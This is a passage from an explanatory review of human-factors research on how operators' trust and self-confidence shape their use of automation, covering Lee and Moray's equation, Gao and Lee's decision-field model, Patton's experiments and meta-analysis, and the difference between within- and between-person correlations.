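The equation could also fit well if the choice partly shaped the ratings. It pairs each trial's ratings with use on that same trial. In the first experiment, participants gave their ratings after each trial. If they did the same in the later experiments, someone who had just spent six minutes in manual control might have rated her self-confidence highly because that made sense of what she had done.

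The operator might also have become better at manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a later pasteurizer experiment by Katrina See in which self-confidence rose markedly when operators used manual control during faults in the automation. The choice of mode therefore influenced the ratings, at least for self-confidence. Self-confidence could also influence the choice of mode, and the two could reinforce each other. If a fault makes an operator take over, practice could make her more confident, and that confidence could keep her in manual control after the fault has gone.

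Using ratings from one trial to predict choices on the next would put the supposed cause before its effect. This still would not settle whether the relationship is causal, because operators who stay in one mode for many trials make the same choice before and after each rating. An experimenter would learn more by changing self-confidence directly, for instance by making the plant harder to run by hand without altering the automatic controllers. According to the rule, operators should then switch to automatic control.

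Lee and Moray came close to this test in a study they reported in a 1992 conference paper. Operators kept using manual control even when disturbances made it harder. Turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so Lee and Moray ruled out effort as the explanation and inferred a bias toward persisting with manual control.

The terms of the 1994 equation suggest three possible explanations for this. The operators' self-confidence may not have fallen as far as their performance did, they may have had a standing preference for manual control, or they may have stayed in manual control because they were already using it. Starting some operators in automatic control would help separate the last two explanations. Operators who prefer manual control should switch to it, while those with strong inertia should stay in automatic control.

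In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, as they had in Muir and Moray's study. If this was true of controllers that were running, the trust ratings reflected more than the switch settings, because they also varied with how closely people watched. The result would mean less for controllers that were off, since an operator has to watch any part of the plant that she is running by hand.

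The finding also shows a limitation of the 1994 equation, which covers only how much work an operator gives to a controller. An operator who distrusts a controller can leave it on and check it constantly, and this would still count as full use in the equation. How operators divide their attention can matter as much as the mode they choose. Lee calculated how likely operators were to look at each source of information next, given their current one, and found that certain sequences were associated with poor performance.

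### Preference that builds up to a threshold

The 1994 equation also doesn't describe how one person comes to switch between manual and automatic control. It predicts that Anna will use automatic control 62% of the time on one trial and 51% on the next, but operators mostly used it for a whole trial or not at all. Such predictions make sense as averages for a group in which some people have switched and others have not.

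To model that process, Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. According to this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of her options while she deliberates. Her preference builds up until it crosses a threshold, and then she decides.

Gao and Lee illustrate the theory with arbitrary payoffs for an operator who is unsure which kind of fault will occur.

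| Choice | Fault in automatic control | Fault that impairs manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | −500 | +500 |
| Manual | +200 | −200 |

Suppose she gives the fault in automatic control 30% of her attention on average and the other fault 70%. If she values the payoffs at face value, automatic control is worth 0.3 × (−500) + 0.7 × 500 = 200 to her, and manual control is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (−200) = −80. The average difference, *d*, is 280 in favor of automatic control. At any particular moment she may be thinking mainly about a fault in automatic control, and her preference then moves the other way. It changes according to the equation:

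P(n) = (1 − s) P(n − 1) + d + ε(n)

P(n) is her preference for automatic over manual control at step *n* of her deliberation, *s* is the rate at which earlier preference fades, and ε(n) is the random effect of her shifting attention. She chooses automatic control if P rises above a threshold θ, and manual control if it falls below −θ.

The original theory covers a single decision, but a plant operator makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what she sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience and replaced *d* with *s* × *d* so that preference settles at the true difference between the options. Their version follows Fishbein and Ajzen's chain from belief to attitude to intention to behavior.

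An operator has one belief about how capable the automatic controller is and another about how capable she is by hand. When she can observe a capability, the belief about it moves toward the truth:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

When she cannot observe it, the belief drifts back to where it started:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) [B(0) − B(n − 1)]

Trust follows the belief about the controller, B_A, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control, B_M. Preference is the difference between them:

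T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s) SC(n − 1) + s B_M(n) + ε(n)

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | True capability of the controller, or of the operator working by hand |
| B, B(0) | Her belief about that capability, and her initial belief |
| b₁ | How poorly the display conveys capability; 1 means perfectly clear |
| b₀ | How slowly an unchecked belief returns to its initial value; 1 means at once |
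| T, SC | Trust and self-confidence |
| s | How quickly trust and self-confidence follow beliefs, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once) |
| ε | Random variation, drawn separately for trust and for self-confidence, with variance σ² |
| P, z | Preference for automatic control, and its value at the start (the bias) |
| θ | Threshold that preference must cross before she switches |

An operator switches from automatic to manual control when P falls below −θ, and back to automatic when P rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, she keeps her current mode.

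### A fault and a repair

The table below follows one operator through a fault. The numbers are invented, and there is no random variation. Her self-confidence stays at 0.60, b₁ is 2, *s* is 0.5 and θ is 0.20. The controller's capability drops from 0.90 to 0.20 for four steps and then recovers. She can observe this capability in either mode.

| Step | Belief in the controller | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode |
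|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.13 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.18 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.27 | Manual |
| 5 (after the repair) | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 | Manual |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.23 | Automatic |

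Her trust in the controller changes gradually, but she switches abruptly to manual control at step 4 and back to automatic at step 9. She leaves the controller on at steps 2 and 3 even though she trusts it less than herself, and she still works by hand at steps 7 and 8 even though she trusts it more than herself.

The operator is slow to switch between manual and automatic control for two reasons. She needs time to change her mind, because her belief lags behind the controller's actual capability and her trust lags behind her belief. The threshold for switching then delays her from acting on the change. A clearer display would shorten only the time she needs to change her mind.

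### Testing the model on See's experiment

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from See's experiment, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults of increasing size affected automatic control on one day and manual control on another. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise.

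The model simulated 100 operators and predicted how many would spend a given share of each trial in automatic control. It accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in the four conditions, which combined the two kinds of sound with the two orders of faults. Its values for trust and self-confidence also followed participants' average ratings fairly well. The correlations for trust ranged from .73 to .90. For self-confidence, they were .82 to .86 in three conditions but .47 in the fourth, largely because one person's self-confidence collapsed when the fault began.

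Participants who heard the meaningful sound showed less inertia in trust and reliance. Gao and Lee represented this with a b₁ of 2 for the sound and 10 for the noise, so simulated operators corrected half of an error in their beliefs at each step with the sound and a tenth with the noise. Some apparent stubbornness in operators may therefore come from displays that give too little information.

Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fit these same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not enough and that the model needs tests on other tasks. Their trials of different settings are more informative than the overall fit. The table gives the results for participants who heard the meaningful sound and encountered the manual faults first.

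| Version of the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 79% |
| Perfectly clear display (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Trust and self-confidence follow beliefs at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| No initial bias (z = 0) | 77% |
| No random variation (σ² = 0) | 48% |
| Trust and self-confidence never follow beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

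The threshold matters most. Without it, simulated operators switch back and forth within a trial, which real participants rarely did. If it is very high, they never leave the mode they start in. The model fits nearly as well when *s* is 1, which makes trust the operator's current belief about the controller plus random variation, so slow changes in trust add almost nothing to the prediction of choices. See's data on choices therefore give little reason to separate trust from belief, although the ratings might.

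The threshold also describes behavior more than it explains it. Gao and Lee interpret it as the amount of deliberation a decision requires, and expect it to be higher when the decision is important, complex or risky. A habit of finishing each trial in the same mode would produce the same pattern. Raising the stakes could help distinguish the two explanations, since only Gao and Lee's predicts that operators will then need a larger difference before they switch.

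Bias has a much smaller role than in the 1994 equation, partly because of how Gao and Lee set up the simulation. They gave every simulated operator the same initial preference and calculated manual capability entirely from the faults. The simulated operators therefore differ only by chance, not in skill or fondness for automation. The model can reproduce how many people switch, but it cannot explain why Anna and Ben choose differently.

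Gao and Lee gave all the operators an initial preference for automatic control because See's participants tended to favor it, whereas the operators in the 1992 conference paper had persisted with manual control. Each of See's trials began in automatic control, so some of her participants' apparent preference may have been inertia, since people who never switch modes appear to prefer the one they started in.

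The simulated operators also reproduced the S-shaped relation between ratings and use that earlier experiments had found. Gao and Lee fitted a curve to the simulation in which the chance of using automatic control is about 61% when trust equals self-confidence, 95% when trust is 0.5 higher, and 11% when it is 0.5 lower. The smooth curve is compatible with abrupt switching by individuals, because at any difference between trust and self-confidence some operators have crossed the threshold and others have not.

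### When the operator cannot see a recovery

The effect of a repair depends on whether an operator can judge a controller without using it. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar, which he can watch even when he does not accept its information, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which a user can judge only by using it.

In the worked example, the operator could see that the controller had recovered, and she returned to it five steps after taking over. If she could judge it only while it was on, she would stay in manual control for about 95 steps, because with Gao and Lee's b₀ of 50 her belief would close only 2% of the remaining gap at each step. She would then return only because her bad impression had faded, without having learned that the controller had recovered.

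Gao and Lee suggest that whether operators can observe automation while it is idle may explain why some experimenters found that people soon resumed using it after a failure, while others found that trust did not fully recover. In their simulation, operators behaved the same way in both conditions until the fault ended. Those who could not observe the idle controller were then slower to return to it, although both groups had started with the same trust and seen the same fault.

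## Later experiments in which people choose whether to use the machine

Lee and Moray based their rule, that people use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves, on experiments with simulated pasteurization plants. Later researchers tested the rule with a supposed human partner, with professional pilots and in tasks such as route planning. Self-confidence often mattered in these experiments, and in some it predicted use better than trust did.

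### The same controller, presented as a colleague

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) used the same plant in two conditions. In one, participants could hand the pump to an automatic controller. In the other, they could hand it to what they believed was another operator, although the same automatic controller ran the pump.

In the first of two experiments, trust was related to delegation whether participants believed their partner was a human or a machine, but less strongly for the supposed human. According to Lee and See, trust also developed in much the same way in both cases, and dropped quickly when the partner's performance declined. In the second experiment, participants who thought they seemed less trustworthy to their partner were more likely to hand over the pump, but only when they believed the partner was human.

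The rule does not account for this influence. An operator may be confident that she can run the pump and still hand it over because she thinks her colleague has a low opinion of her. Lee and See report one explanation, that people feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human partner. An experimenter could test this by telling participants in both conditions that they alone will be responsible for any spoiled milk.

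People's stated preferences can also conflict with their choices. Lee and See cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from the automated aids.

### Confidence without competence

Riley, who named misuse and disuse with Parasuraman, ran his mid-1990s experiments with laboratory tasks that had no direct connection to real systems. In one comparison, students were more self-confident than pilots, tended to distrust the automation and gave it fewer tasks. This fits the rule, but higher self-confidence and lower trust both favored manual control, so we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more. Lee and See report that the pilots' greater familiarity with automation may explain the result.

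Riley also found that self-confidence influenced use, even though it poorly predicted how well people did the task. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cautions that Riley varied so many things at once that their separate effects are hard to identify. Liu, Fuld and Wickens had found a similar gap between confidence and skill in 1993. Their participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modeled on their behavior and performed exactly as well.

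Kantowitz and colleagues studied drivers with a navigation aid that made mistakes. Trust and reliance fell further among drivers in a familiar city, where their self-confidence was high, than among those in an unfamiliar one. Lee and See treat this as an effect of self-confidence, but drivers who know a city can also judge the aid more easily, because they see at once that a route is bad when a stranger may never find out.

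### When reliability changes the choice

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) had people plan routes by hand or with an automated aid. According to Patton, participants used the aid less when they had more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid. They used it more when it was more reliable, but those who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use it than those who planned them well. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2016), by contrast, found that reliability did not affect how much automation people chose.

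The rule is one way to reconcile these results. Patton cites a study from 2000 by Moray and colleagues in which a machine's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. Suppose a less reliable aid lowers three people's trust from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale. Under the rule, a person whose self-confidence is 7 would switch to manual control, a person at 4 would keep using the aid, and a person at 9 would already have been working by hand. Reliability will therefore have little effect on use in a group where few people have similar levels of trust and self-confidence.

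Trust and self-confidence may be more connected than this example assumes. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to identify the dominant color in a display with help from automation. When participants' self-confidence rose, the automation's reliability had more influence on their trust. Williams, Yuh and Jain allow for such connections by modeling trust and self-confidence together as hidden states that change with certain probabilities. They estimate these states from people's behavior and ratings, and want autonomous systems to be able to correct either one.

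In some emergencies, people have no time to choose whether to use the machine. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analyzed people's trust in automation that can take over decisions when time is short. They thought such automation was necessary for safety, but it was not obvious that people would accept it. In a 2000 paper on fault management, they discussed giving automation the final authority in such cases. An operator's trust then affects whether she accepts the arrangement, but no longer determines whether she or the machine acts.

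### Trucks and packages

Patton wanted to test the rule with more people while changing fewer things at once. In the first of three experiments, about 150 students did two tasks side by side. On one half of the screen, packages filled a truck, and students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they matched package codes made of letters. An aid displayed "DISPATCH" in large red letters over the truck and was right for 13 trucks out of 15. After working with and without the aid, students chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with hard ones.

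Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it twice trusted it no more than those who chose it once. Self-confidence was highest among students who never chose the aid, lower among those who chose it once and lowest among those who chose it twice. The difference between trust and self-confidence also distinguished the three groups, as the rule predicts.

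The point at which people switched fits the rule less well. Students rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on average, yet between 55 and 60% of them turned the aid on. They may have used the two scales differently. Turning on the aid was also a smaller step than handing over a pump, because the aid only gave reminders and students still watched the truck and pressed the button themselves.

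Harder codes lowered accuracy at dispatching trucks from 63% to 57% but did not change how many students used the aid. The students' self-confidence hardly changed either, so Patton suggests that they did not realize they were doing worse. The result is compatible with the rule, under which use changes only if one of the ratings changes.

However, the rule cannot explain why students who first did the task by hand used the aid more than those who began with it, because the average gap between self-confidence and trust was almost the same in both groups (1.00 and 1.03). Patton suggests that starting by hand made the aid's benefit more noticeable. If so, people's choices depend partly on how they compare working with and without the aid, which neither rating measures.

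### Finding the hostile ship

In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship around a screen and tried to work out which other ship was following them. Two machine learning models analyzed the ships' movements and marked suspicious ones in yellow or red. Participants did 16 trials by hand, then 16 with this aid. In the last eight trials, the aid was off unless participants turned it on.

The aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use it (correlation .007). After each trial, participants learned whether their answer was right, but not whether they or the aid had made the mistake, so they may not have known how much the aid helped. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) addresses this problem by studying how feedback affects ratings of trust and self-confidence when a machine's reliability changes.

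The second experiment supports the rule only weakly, although Patton counts it as support. Use of the aid correlated at .25 with trust and at .27 with trust minus self-confidence, and neither correlation was statistically significant. With only 50 people, a correlation of .27 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to .5. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never used the aid. Patton also collected the ratings only at the end, so they do not capture changes from one trial to the next.

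The number of other ships varied from five to 20. Participants used the aid in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% of trials with 20. The difference between those two conditions was significant, but the comparison across all four levels of difficulty was not. The aid also got worse as ships were added, marking the hostile one 89% of the time with five ships and 62% with 20, so people had less reason to trust it when they needed more help.

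The third experiment used the same task with 86 people. One group started with two ships and the other with 28, and both then faced 15. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after two than after 28, which would have separated perceived difficulty from actual difficulty. But the groups rated 15 ships about equally hard. Comparing different numbers of ships was more informative, because this time participants gave ratings after each block in which they had a choice.

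| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials with the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid and the gap between trust and self-confidence both rose sharply between two and 15 ships and changed little after that. Almost all of the change in the gap came from self-confidence. In the group that started with two ships, average trust stayed at 3.2 when the number rose to 15, while average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. These were the same people, so a lasting fondness for automation cannot explain why they used the aid more. But the task had also become harder, which might have led them to use the aid more regardless of their self-confidence.

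Patton used regression to separate these explanations. The number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use when the analysis included both. Each extra point of self-confidence reduced the odds of using the aid by about a third. Trust predicted use in a simpler analysis, but not once the number of ships was included.

Trust may still matter despite this result. Its effect in the simpler analysis was only just significant, so a small change in the estimate was enough to make it non-significant. All participants also had to try the aid before they could choose whether to use it. Patton points out that people who distrust self-driving cars may never turn one on, and an experiment with compulsory practice cannot detect this effect of trust.

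How much each rating matters may also depend on how hard the task is. With two ships, use of the aid correlated at −.30 with self-confidence, and people who trusted the aid more were no more likely to use it. With 28 ships, use correlated at .31 with trust and only −.09 with self-confidence. Perhaps self-confidence matters most when people have a reasonable chance of doing the task alone, and trust matters more when nearly everyone needs help. Each correlation comes from fewer than 50 people, so this pattern should be tested again.

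Perceived difficulty is a less convincing explanation for use of the aid. Both rose as ships were added, but people who found the task harder than others did were not more likely to use it. There is stronger evidence that a large change in the difficulty of the automated task affects use than that perceived difficulty has a separate effect.

The gap between trust and self-confidence correlated with use at .32 across all conditions, compared with −.28 for self-confidence alone and .12 for trust alone. The gap therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in use. Lee and Moray's experiments produced much higher figures, 60 to 86%, partly because their equation also included inertia and bias.

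Subtracting one rating from another combines the errors in both, so Patton also asked participants directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, which avoided comparing ratings from two different scales. The answers predicted use slightly less well than the subtraction did, with a correlation of .24, apparently because people can think a machine is better at a task without wanting to use it.

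### Choosing a machine and following its advice

Wiczorek and Meyer found a different balance between trust and self-confidence in a 2019 experiment where the automation was always present and people decided whether to go along with it. Trust affected their reliance, but self-confidence did not. Patton suggests that turning a machine on and agreeing with its output are different decisions. That may be right, but it does not explain why self-confidence had no effect, since people who are sure of their own judgment have an obvious reason to overrule advice.

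A better comparison would measure both the decision to use a machine and the decision to override it in the same people. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) recorded trust, self-confidence, use and manual override while 82 people ran a simulated smart home with four automated components. If someone turned on a component and then overrode it, a measure of use alone would miss the override.

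People may also use a machine to free themselves for something else. Participants in Patton's ship experiments had no other task, but a driver may turn on automatic steering so that she can eat breakfast, however well she thinks she drives. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* suggests modeling this by multiplying the person's own ability by a coefficient, γ, that is below 1 when she would rather not do the task by hand. If she succeeds 90% of the time and the machine 80%, a γ of 0.8 lowers her 90% to 72%, so she chooses the machine. Researchers would need to estimate γ separately, for example by varying how urgent the other task is, because a γ inferred from the choice itself could explain any choice.

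The same issue arises with AI systems that write. Patton predicts that students are more likely to cheat with ChatGPT if they doubt that they can do an assignment well and trust ChatGPT to do it. None of the three experiments tested this. Students may also use ChatGPT to save an evening's work, or avoid it for fear of punishment, regardless of how well they think they could write the essay themselves.

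## How closely trust ratings track reliance across studies

Experiments on whether people rely on the machines they trust are often small and have given very different answers. Patton pooled earlier results in the 2023 dissertation that includes the truck and ship experiments, and Patton and Wickens published the review as *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024). They found that, on average, people who trust a machine more than others do are hardly more likely to rely on it.

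### An average correlation of .15

Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for peer-reviewed papers. To be included, a paper had to measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by what people did, such as turning a machine on or agreeing with its output. Patton excluded many papers because they did not report enough statistics, and averaged 25 correlations from ten papers.

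The 25 correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, with a mean of .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Patton gives the mean as .13 in the discussion without explaining the difference, and Patton and Wickens call it "quite low" in their abstract without giving a number. Patton also describes .15 as a weighted mean, but the correlations average .15 when each counts equally and .17 when larger samples count for more. These differences hardly matter because all three figures are so low.

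Repeated samples are a bigger problem. A 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues includes two correlations from 360 people and three from groups of 120, who are probably the same 360 people divided up. Those five correlations account for half of the total weight when correlations are weighted by sample size. If we average the correlations within each paper before averaging across papers, the mean rises to .23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

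The papers also measured different kinds of reliance. In studies of alarms, compliance means acting on a warning, while reliance in a narrower sense means carrying on as normal when the alarm is silent. An operator who thinks an alarm is rarely false but often misses faults may act on its warnings but not carry on as normal when it is silent, so one trust rating may not predict both. But mixing the measures does not explain the low average, because the average correlation is also low for each measure separately (.13 for compliance, .21 for reliance in the narrower sense and .07 for turning a machine on).

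### The correlations from the plant experiments

Three of the lowest correlations, −.23, −.18 and −.17, come from Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 operators. Patton labels all three "use" and does not say how they differ. They may be for the two pumps and the heater, or for the three days of the experiment. Taken literally, they mean that operators with more trust used automatic control slightly less. But with only 18 people, the true correlation behind the −.23 could plausibly be anywhere from about −.6 to .3.

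Muir and Moray's two experiments produced correlations of −.16 and .71, each from six people. Patton attributes the .71 to the second experiment, so the −.16 presumably comes from the first. In the abstract of *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray mention only "a high positive correlation" between trust and use. They may have meant the second experiment, or they may have been describing how each operator's use changed with her trust.

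Six people are too few to show that the experiments disagree, even though the two figures look contradictory. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.86 to .75 in the first experiment and from −.24 to .97 in the second.

### One person over time and different people

John Lee's time-series model accounted for far more of the variation in operators' use of automatic control than Patton's 2%, partly because it included inertia and bias. Lee also followed operators from trial to trial, which makes it possible to measure whether an operator uses a machine more when her own trust rises (a within-person correlation). Patton's correlations are between-person, so they measure whether operators with more trust use a machine more than operators with less.

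The two can even have opposite signs. Suppose three operators rate their trust from 1 to 10 before and after an engineer improves a controller.

| Operator | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 60% | 80% |
| B | 5 | 7 | 40% | 60% |
| C | 7 | 9 | 20% | 40% |

Each operator's trust rises by 2 points and her use by 20 percentage points, so use rises with trust within each person. But C, who trusts the controller most, uses it least both before and after the improvement, and the correlation between people is −1. A researcher who pooled all six pairs of numbers without regard to operator would get a correlation of −.45 and might conclude that trust discourages use.

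Differences in skill could produce this pattern. C may run the plant so well by hand that she seldom needs even a very good controller, while A may need help from a controller she doubts. If operators' skill varied independently of their trust, the between-person correlation would be weak instead of negative, and each operator's use could still rise and fall with her trust.

Most experiments also give everyone the same machine, which removes the main reason for trust to vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 63 correlations from 16 studies of what shapes trust. Characteristics of the automation correlated with trust at .41 on average, and characteristics of the person at only .16. When everyone rates the same controller, many of the remaining differences may come from how people use the rating scale. Two operators with the same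 opinion of the controller may rate it 7 and 5. This matters less when a researcher compares each operator's ratings only with that operator's earlier ones.

An engineer who wants to know whether raising operators' trust will lead them to use a controller more needs the within-person correlation. A manager who wants to predict from a questionnaire which operators will use it needs the between-person correlation, and Patton's average suggests the questionnaire will be of little help.

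### When a machine becomes more reliable

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied a machine's reliability. Trust ratings and reliance both increased with reliability, but trust increased twice as fast. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe this result as an effect size more than twice as large for trust as for reliance. An effect size is usually the difference between two conditions relative to the spread of scores. For example, a more reliable controller might raise average trust by 0.8 standard deviations and average use by 0.4.

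Trust ratings may respond more than use does because a person who has just watched a machine succeed is largely rating its reliability when she rates her trust. Her use of the machine also depends on her workload and her own skill, which may not have changed. If she already used it 95% of the time, her use had little room to grow.

Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the link between reliability and reliance. This is what one would expect if reliability affects reliance through trust, but the experimenters, like Lee and Moray, only measured trust and did not control it.

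Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found the reverse of Patton and Wickens's pattern. Their participants identified colors with an aid whose reliability rose from 50 to 100% for one group and fell from 100 to 50% for the other. Participants' reliance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust ratings did not differ between the groups at any point. People can evidently adjust how they use a machine without reporting a change in trust.

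### Trust and watching the machine

Patton separately averaged four correlations between trust and monitoring and got −.14. One of the four, .35, came from a study in which people had to click to see additional information before they accepted or rejected advice. Patton considered clicking too unlike glancing to include. The other three correlations averaged −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, and trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in monitoring.

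Excluding the study is defensible, but clicking for more information is also a deliberate way of checking advice, and that study produced the one positive result. Of the remaining three correlations, two come from a paper in which 35 people rated both their general and their situational trust, and the third comes from six of Muir and Moray's operators. In Drzakowski's dissertation at Michigan State University, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an optional automatic screener. Students who trusted the screener more used it more but also monitored it more, possibly because a person has to use a machine before she can check how it is doing.

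How closely trust tracks reliance may also depend on what people trust about a machine. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and measured trust on each of Lee and See's three bases. People looked at the automation less when they had more trust in its performance, but trust in its process or purpose showed no such relationship. This makes sense, because people can see what a controller is doing by looking at a gauge, but they can learn little that way about why it was built.

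Workload also affects where people look. In two of the studies that Patton reviewed, people looked at the automated task less when they had more to do. Their trust stayed the same in one study and fell in the other, so looking less was not a sign of more trust in either.

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), forty drivers each took two drives in a simulated automated car and rated their trust eight times per drive. The first drive was in sunshine and the second in heavy rain, with slight swerves and a threatened loss of pay. In the second drive, they trusted the car less, took over more often and monitored more. Rain gives drivers reason to watch the road however much they trust the car, so lower trust may not have caused the extra monitoring.

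In a third drive, the car swerved strongly for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust dropped at once and then gradually recovered, while monitoring rose when the failure started and fell as soon as it ended. The drivers' monitoring therefore followed the car's behavior more closely than it followed their trust.

### When trust should predict reliance

Trust could still predict reliance well in some situations, even if the average is .15. In a 2015 review summarized by Patton, Hoff and Bashir proposed that the link is weaker when people cannot judge how much a machine is helping them and when they have less freedom to choose whether to use it. Like Lee and See, they list things that can change reliance without changing trust, such as the available alternatives.

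The condition that operators be free to choose whether to use the automation matters partly for a statistical reason. If plant rules require every operator to leave the controller on, use is 100% for everyone and cannot correlate with trust ratings.

Pharmer and colleagues' experiments met both conditions. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an imperfect aid. They were free to reject the advice and saw a score after each maneuver. Trust correlated with following the advice at .45 in the first experiment and at .59 and .67 in the two groups of the second. The .45 is already among Patton's 25 correlations. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low because most of the variation in compliance remains unexplained, but they are far above Patton's average.

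They may also be too high. The students rated their trust only once, after all 40 scenarios, and reported in the next question whether they had followed the advice. A student who remembered following it may have given a trust rating to match.

In the second of these experiments, students followed 81% of the aid's advice on easy problems and 64% on hard ones, where the aid made more mistakes. Pharmer and colleagues infer that the mistakes reduced trust, which in turn reduced compliance. But the students rated their trust only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether it differed between easy and hard problems. They may instead have followed less of the advice on hard problems because they could see that some of it was bad.

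Trust ratings can fail to predict reliance even when people are free to choose whether to use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 military aviators who performed four tasks at once and could use automation for each. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted their use of it. They turned it on more often for tasks that changed continually, such as tracking, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was higher. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the effects of task and workload were large enough to detect.

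Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also report, from research on combat systems, that the link between trust and reliance grew stronger with more complex automation and in more novel situations. An operator who cannot predict what a complex machine will do has little besides her trust to go on. But complex machines are also harder to judge, which should weaken the link by Hoff and Bashir's account.

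### Using reliance as a measure of trust

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues call reliance a "behavioral proxy measure for trust", although they acknowledge that the strength of the relationship varies widely. A behavioral measure is attractive because a computer can log it continuously without interrupting the operator. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to strongly support using one. The study grouped people's interactions with an AI assistant by each person's most recent trust rating, then calculated how often people accepted the assistant's advice at each level of trust. Trust and acceptance correlated at .80 to .95 across several tasks.

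These correlations use averages over groups of decisions, which hide most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people accept 40% of advice when their trust is 0, 42% when it is 1, and so on up to 60% when it is 10. The correlation between trust and the acceptance rate is 1. But if each level of trust is equally common, the correlation between trust and whether someone accepts any one piece of advice is only about .13. The grouped figures are good evidence that acceptance tends to rise with trust, but they do not show that a researcher could infer someone's trust from the advice that person accepted.

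Patton's average correlation of .15 allows a rough estimate of how poorly reliance would show which of two operators trusts a machine more. If trust and reliance both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the operator who relies on the machine more will also trust it more in about 55 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust, but at a correlation of −.31, the operator who monitors less would trust the machine more in only about 60 of 100 pairs.

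Reliance is therefore not an adequate substitute for a trust rating when researchers compare people. When the same people use a machine whose reliability changes while their workload and skill do not, changes in reliance can roughly indicate whether trust has risen or fallen, although Holland and colleagues' results show that this can fail even then. Even with a strong within-person correlation, a researcher could not infer from reliance how much an operator trusts the machine. In the invented example, A and B both reach 60% use, but A's trust rating is 3 and B's is 7.

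An engineer who only wants to know whether operators will use a controller can measure use directly, without asking about trust. Trust is still worth asking about, according to Patton, because an operator with a heavy workload may have to depend on a machine she distrusts, and the stress and extra checking can distract her from her other tasks.

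## Trust and reliance in working systems

Operators at work may endanger people, have years of experience with the same machine, or have to follow rules about when to use it. Observing them can show how people rely on machines under these conditions, which simulated plants seldom reproduce. But an observer does not control when the machine fails or how busy the operator is, so it is harder to tell why an operator takes over from the machine.

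### British rail signalers

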